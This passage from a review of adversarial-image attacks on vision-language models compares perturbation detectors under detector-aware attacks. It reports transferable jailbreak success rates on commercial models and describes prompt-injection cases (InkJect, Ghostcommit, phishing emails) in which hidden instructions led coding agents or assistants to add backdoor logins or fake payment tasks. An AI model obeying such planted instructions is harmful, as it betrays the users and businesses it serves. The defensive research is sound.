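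Another result suggests that the attack was weak. With seven or ten encoders, MirrorCheck was only 91% to 92% accurate against one ordinary attack on the same captioning model, UniDiffuser. An attacker who knew the detector could have used that attack, so an accuracy above 98% is unlikely to reflect the strongest attack available to them. Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck also remained effective in a second detector-aware test with a different objective.

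The result might not carry over to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak doesn't have to misdescribe the image. In a caption attack, the attacker's two goals conflict, since the caption has to be wrong while the picture generated from it has to resemble the original.

Randomising a detector can also help an attacker who keeps trying, because an image that a fixed detector would flag every time may get past a randomised one on a later upload. An operator who randomises a detector therefore also needs to limit repeated attempts.

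### The response-profile detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector against both fixed and detector-aware attacks. The detector uses CLIP-style models to measure how well an image matches 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The score for prompt i is

sᵢ(x) = cos(image vector, vector of prompt i).

A photograph of a ship should match prompts about vehicles, but it will also match other prompts to some extent. An attack that makes the model call the ship a frog may disturb this wider pattern of matches, even if the model is confident in that label.

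The detector summarises the pattern in 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of these give the sum of the positive scores, the average, the spread and the highest score for each of the seven categories. Others measure whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores, and how far the scores in the two strongest categories are from those of clean images.

Two of the numbers measure stability. The detector makes three slightly altered versions of the image, using changes such as a small shift, a mild blur or a change in contrast. It then calculates

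- the average cosine similarity between the original image vector and the altered ones
- the average distance between the original list of 70 scores and the altered lists.

One test photograph of a ship had an average similarity of 0.68 and an average distance of 0.12. As in JailGuard, the idea is that a slight alteration affects an attack differently from an ordinary photograph.

The stability measurements were the most useful addition to the category measurements. In one experiment, the category measurements alone detected 74% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the stability measurements raised the detection rate to 88%, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 93%. A small neural network with about 52,000 parameters combines the numbers into a final score.

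The table shows the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs in ten classes. PGD changes each colour value by at most about 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on STL-10. CW is designed to keep the total change small, and Flow bends the image slightly. The fixed-attack results are for the ViT-B/16 encoder, and the detector-aware results are for a variant of it.

| Images and attack | Fixed attack, included in training | Fixed attack, after training on PGD only | Detector-aware attack |
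|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | – | 0.860 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

An unfamiliar attack lowers the AUROC somewhat, but a detector-aware attack lowers it much more. The average AUROC falls from about 0.995 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.986 to 0.84 on STL-10.

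Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains substantial discrimination in the detector-aware test, and it does remain well above chance. But they don't report how many attacks it catches at a strict threshold in that test, which an operator needs to know.

If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate can be roughly estimated from the AUROC. This assumption fits the one published operating point well. For a fixed PGD attack with an AUROC of 0.987, the estimated true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate is 93%, and the measured rate was 92.9%. For the detector-aware PGD attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.824, the estimate is about 37% at a 5% false-positive rate and about 16% at 1%. The real scores may be distributed differently, but under any distribution, a detector with that AUROC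 can catch at most 83% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the same comparison on four simpler geometric detectors of the kind used in GeoDetect. These did worse, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.63 to 0.78 on STL-10. GeoDetect's neighbour-distance check had been nearly perfect against fixed attacks when used with one version of CLIP.

The response-profile detector's average AUROC was about 0.10 higher than the best geometric detector's on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 higher on STL-10. It may be more robust, or the attack may have had more trouble with a detector that combines many measurements and several versions of the image. It is hard to tell which, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed one of the five detectors they compared and give few details of how they adapted the attacks.

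The attacker's knowledge of the detector probably explains much of the fall from the fixed-attack to the detector-aware results, but the figures don't isolate its effect. The detector-aware comparison used a slightly different encoder and had its own sample sizes and validation procedure, and there are no fixed-attack results from the same set-up.

All these attacks tried to make the model misclassify an image, and none was a jailbreak. As with GeoDetect, a jailbreak might disturb the encoder's output less and so be harder to detect. But a jailbreak also has to make a long harmful answer probable, which could leave the attacker less freedom to avoid detection. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment with jailbreak images.

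### Which detectors have faced this test

| Detector | Detector-aware test in the main text of the paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | Yes, with attacks on image classification | AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Four geometric detectors | Yes, in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison | AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 |
| MirrorCheck, randomised | Yes, with attacks on captions | Accuracy above 98% with seven or more encoders, on ten image–caption pairs |
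| DE-FIVE | None | – |
| NEARSIDE | None | – |
| RCS | None | – |
| SALLIE | None | – |

The detector-aware tests in the table all used attacks that make a model misread a picture. DE-FIVE, NEARSIDE and RCS were tested on optimised jailbreak images, but only on fixed ones. The table therefore has no result for an attacker who tries to both jailbreak a VLM and avoid a detector, which is the case that matters most for a service that hosts an open model.

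*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* warns that attackers could study RCS and design attacks to circumvent it. Huang and colleagues say that NEARSIDE is intended to detect the kinds of attack they examined. In the DE-FIVE paper, Zhong and colleagues describe their framework as robust, but their evidence comes from fixed attacks.

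The earlier scores for FeatureLens and LoD also come from tests with existing attacks. Kadvil and colleagues went a little further with VALD by testing a crop-resistant attack, which resembles one built by someone who expects some defence but doesn't know which one.

A future test should report how often an image both jailbreaks the model and gets past the detector. Suppose 50 of 100 detector-aware images jailbreak the model and 60 get past the detector, but only 15 do both. The detector misses most of the images, yet it cuts the attacker's success rate from at least 50% to 15%, which an AUROC would not show. If the joint success rate is low, the researchers also need to check that their search can find images that do both when they exist, as Carlini and colleagues did for text attacks.

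### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

An alternative to detection is to make the model itself harder to attack. Developers train the visual encoder on perturbed images so that its output changes as little as possible. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) considers this defence against ImgJP, HADES and the optimised images of Qi and colleagues. A robust encoder raises no false alarms and can protect a user who downloads the model, but the training typically covers only perturbations up to a chosen size, and readable text in an image can still carry an attack. A fair comparison with a detector would use images computed against each defence. For image classifiers, Tramèr's reduction suggests comparing a detector at 8/255 with a robust model at 4/255. Rando and colleagues' experiment with circuit breakers gives a rough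 benchmark for detectors, an attack success rate of at most 10%, although they retrained the whole Chameleon model rather than a separate encoder.

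## Evidence from deployed systems

Many of the most widely used VLMs are closed, so attacks on them usually have to transfer from other models. Schaeffer and colleagues rarely achieved transfer even between open models, but some attacks from 2026 transfer better, including to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Jailbreak images on closed models

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, describe UltraBreak, an attack that computes a single image on the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B and reuses it for every request and target model. They tested this image and images from two older methods, also computed on Qwen2-VL-7B, on three commercial models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

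| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 22% | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 12% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Average | 20% | 11% | 15% | 32% |

The older images mostly made these models refuse more often, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results. UltraBreak raised the average by 12 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on about 50 requests (42% is 21 out of 50). The increase on any one model could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the increase across all three.

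Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of this test, partly for ethical reasons and partly so that the companies would be less likely to block them. All three targets are small, inexpensive models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. In a separate experiment with open models, larger targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The result therefore provides little evidence about the largest current models.

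Some of the increase may come from the fixed written instruction that UltraBreak also adds to each request. Cui and colleagues tested this instruction without the image on four open models, using AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Open model | No attack | Added instruction only | Instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 36% |
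| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 93% |

The instruction accounts for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA, but the image accounts for most of it on the other three. The figures for the commercial models combine the two, so the image's share of those 12 points is unknown.

The open models' answers were often useful as well as harmful. Cui and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and the average was 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.79 for LLaVA. If these averages count refusals as zero, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged about 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.85 for LLaVA.

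These results show that an image computed on one VLM can jailbreak models from other families, which Schaeffer and colleagues had largely failed to achieve. But when Cui and colleagues removed UltraBreak's restrictions on the image, average success on the four models fell from 58% to 30%, close to the 26% for the instruction alone. So the earlier negative result still seems to hold for an unrestricted search, but not for image jailbreaks in general.

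UltraBreak's image would probably look odd to a person. The search starts from random pixels instead of a photograph, and the result contains visible patterns that resemble letters.

### Photographs that closed models misdescribe

Subtle perturbations transfer to closed models when the attacker only wants the model to describe a picture wrongly. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, computed such perturbations on five open models, most of them visual encoders. They changed each colour value in a photograph by at most 16/255 so that, to these models, it would resemble an unrelated picture.

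They then asked commercial models to describe 1,000 of the altered photographs. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each description with a description of the second picture and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if it scored at least 0.5.

The success rate averaged 75% across six commercial models, from 67% on GPT-5.4 to 82% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models and measured an average of 67%, with 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. A different attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7.

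These rates are much higher than UltraBreak's, but the attacks only had to change how the model described a photograph. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's safety training, so the 75% does not estimate how often a subtle perturbation could jailbreak a closed model.

Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that reported success rates of 60% to 80% often conflate disturbing a model's answer with getting the attacker's chosen content into it. Jia and colleagues' measure partly avoids this because the description has to resemble the chosen picture. But getting a model to mention a dog is much easier than getting it to write an exact web address or command.

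A wrong description can still do harm. If an online marketplace uses a VLM to screen product photographs, a seller could benefit from making the VLM describe a banned product as a toaster.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. Any image checks these products had did not prevent those answers. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds, and images that a product blocked could have been left out.

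Filtering images gives limited protection. In a smaller test on the first six commercial models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence and 80% after JPEG compression. The most effective of six filters, a neural network that tries to remove perturbations, reduced the success rate to 59%.

A detector might do better against these images than against jailbreaks. The images work by moving a visual encoder's output towards that of another picture. GeoDetect, which measures how unusual an encoder's outputs are, did best against attacks on the encoder. But this is only a guess, because Jia and colleagues tested filters that alter the image, not detectors.

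### Products built from open parts

A commercial product may run on an open-weight model such as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. This model accepts text and images, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows companies to use it in their own products. Customers might see only the company's brand, but an attacker who works out which model the product uses has white-box access to that model.

The safeguards around the model may have open weights too. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that labels images by category of harm and can screen a product's inputs. If a product uses it this way, an attacker could compute gradients for both the main model and the filter. The company running the product might still keep secret its system prompt, its alarm threshold and any further training.

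When a company builds a product on an open-weight model, experiments with white-box access are a better guide to the risk than results on closed models, although further training by the company can weaken the attack.

Other products may combine an open visual encoder with a private language model. Jia and colleagues changed how commercial models described images by attacking encoders that those models may not use, so an attacker who had the right encoder would probably do at least as well. A jailbreak would be harder than changing a description, because the refusal comes from the language model and the attacker has no gradients for it. Companies with closed models usually don't disclose their visual encoders, so outsiders can't tell how many products share one with an open model.

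### What companies disclose about image inputs

Image moderation systems check for prohibited content, such as graphic violence, whereas perturbation detectors check for signs that someone has altered an image to control the model. A panda photograph with a faint optimised perturbation should pass moderation but trigger a perturbation detector.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document from April 2026, describes an image generator's moderation in some detail. A separate multimodal model, trained to reason about content policies, checks all text and images from the user. If any of them violates a policy, the system generates nothing. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, says the newer version builds on the same foundations.

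This protects against users who upload or request prohibited pictures. But the checking model is a VLM, so a perturbation might also change how it interprets the image. An attacker would have to mislead both models with one image, which may be harder than misleading either alone.

For models that answer in text, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The description of these tests doesn't mention optimised perturbations. In its products, OpenAI also runs classifiers that make jailbreaks harder, but it leaves them out of its jailbreak tests to measure the model alone.

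The card also reports prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the figure combines all three kinds of agent, so it does not show how well Astra resists attacks hidden in pixels.

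Anthropic also tested prompt injection and misuse of coding and computer-use agents before it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when a feature called Auto Mode was on. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

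Anthropic also uses classifiers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a classifier system around Claude Fable 5 and safeguards that restrict the model's use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. The activation probe that Cunningham and colleagues developed at Anthropic is more like the detectors in the laboratory experiments. Images affect the activations it reads, so it might detect an image jailbreak, but the published results concern text.

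Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) mentions safety filters and conditional system instructions that operate outside the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists an automated test, "Image to Text Safety", that checks whether the model follows content policies when its input is an image. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes an automated system that continually attacks Gemini to find weaknesses to indirect prompt injection. Google has since released newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

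None of these companies says that any of the safeguards above is designed to detect optimised perturbations. They may have such detectors and not describe them, since a detailed description would help attackers. Without a description or a published test, outsiders can't tell whether a company has one, how many attacks it catches or how often it flags harmless photographs.

### Reported attacks

There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone using an optimised image against a deployed VLM outside research. The closest reports describe demonstrations. For example, a 2025 article from United Nations University discusses University of Oxford research on agents that operate a computer. When an agent took a screenshot containing a specially crafted image, it produced a malicious command that the attacker had chosen.

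Researchers and security companies have also demonstrated attacks that hide instructions in images without computing a perturbation. The security company DeepKeep announced one such attack, InkJect, in July 2026. IT-Online reports that DeepKeep placed near-invisible text in images and stored the images in a public code repository. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The model read the hidden text and also added a login system with administrator credentials that an attacker could use.

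DeepKeep says InkJect worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with varying success rates, which its report does not give. DeepKeep also says some of the images got past text-extraction software, though the models could still read them. It informed OpenAI and Anthropic. The finding is the company's own, and as a security vendor it benefits when businesses worry about such attacks. The finding is still plausible, because Chaikin and Sahib had already demonstrated a similar attack on the Comet browser.

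Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes another attack on coding agents, a proof of concept by the academic ASSET Research Group. The researchers put instructions in an image file and mentioned the file in a document that coding agents read. An agent then followed the instructions during a later task.

Criminals use hidden text to manipulate AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant summarising the inbox present the email as urgent. Barracuda also describes an invoice email containing instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details.

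Those instructions were in the email's text and code, not in an image. An attacker can hide text this way without gradients or knowing which model the victim uses, and so has little reason to compute an adversarial image while hidden text still works. This could change if companies get much better at removing hidden text before a model reads it.

### NVIDIA's advice to developers

In January 2026, NVIDIA published its traffic-light attack on PaliGemma 2 with advice for developers whose systems process untrusted images. The company recommends planning for unexpected output and protecting the whole system, not only the model. It suggests checking inputs and outputs, using its own NeMo Guardrails software, and adding separate safety controls.

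The traffic-light example shows why one measure may not be enough. If the software accepts only "stop" and "go", it will reject "eject" but still accept "go" at a red light, because "go" is valid in other situations. To catch this error, the system needs independent information, such as a signal from the traffic light or a second sensor.

NVIDIA also recommends training and evaluating models on adversarial images, since developers can generate them automatically. It advises developers to consider how much an agent can do without human approval. An assistant that only captions photographs needs less protection than one that can transfer money. Developers can follow most of this advice even if no reliable detector of adversarial perturbations exists.

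### Why few reports do not mean few attacks

An attack that uses an optimised image becomes public only if someone notices it, identifies its cause and publishes the finding, and any of these steps can fail. A user who jailbreaks a model has no reason to report it. The victim of a planted image may see a normal photograph and a wrong answer, and assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

Hidden text is easier to confirm than an optimised perturbation. An investigator can read hidden text in an email's source code or reveal it by increasing an image's contrast. A perturbation looks like noise, and the investigator may need the original photograph or access to the model to show what it does. Investigators would therefore report hidden text more often even if both kinds of attack were equally common.

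Nobody knows how likely an attack is to lead to a public report, but if each attack had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance, there would still be about a 5% chance of no reports after 3,000 attacks.

Optimised images may be rare. They take more skill to make than hidden text, someone running an open model can remove its refusals directly, and published jailbreaks transfer only modestly to closed models.

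A company could investigate this using its own traffic. It could find requests with images that its model answered harmfully, and rerun each one several times with an ordinary photograph in place of the original image. If the model now refuses, the original image probably contributed to the answer. The company would then have to rule out readable text in the image, and cases where the request depends on what the picture shows. This method would work only for images that the company had kept, and it would miss attacks that produced no recognisably harmful answer.
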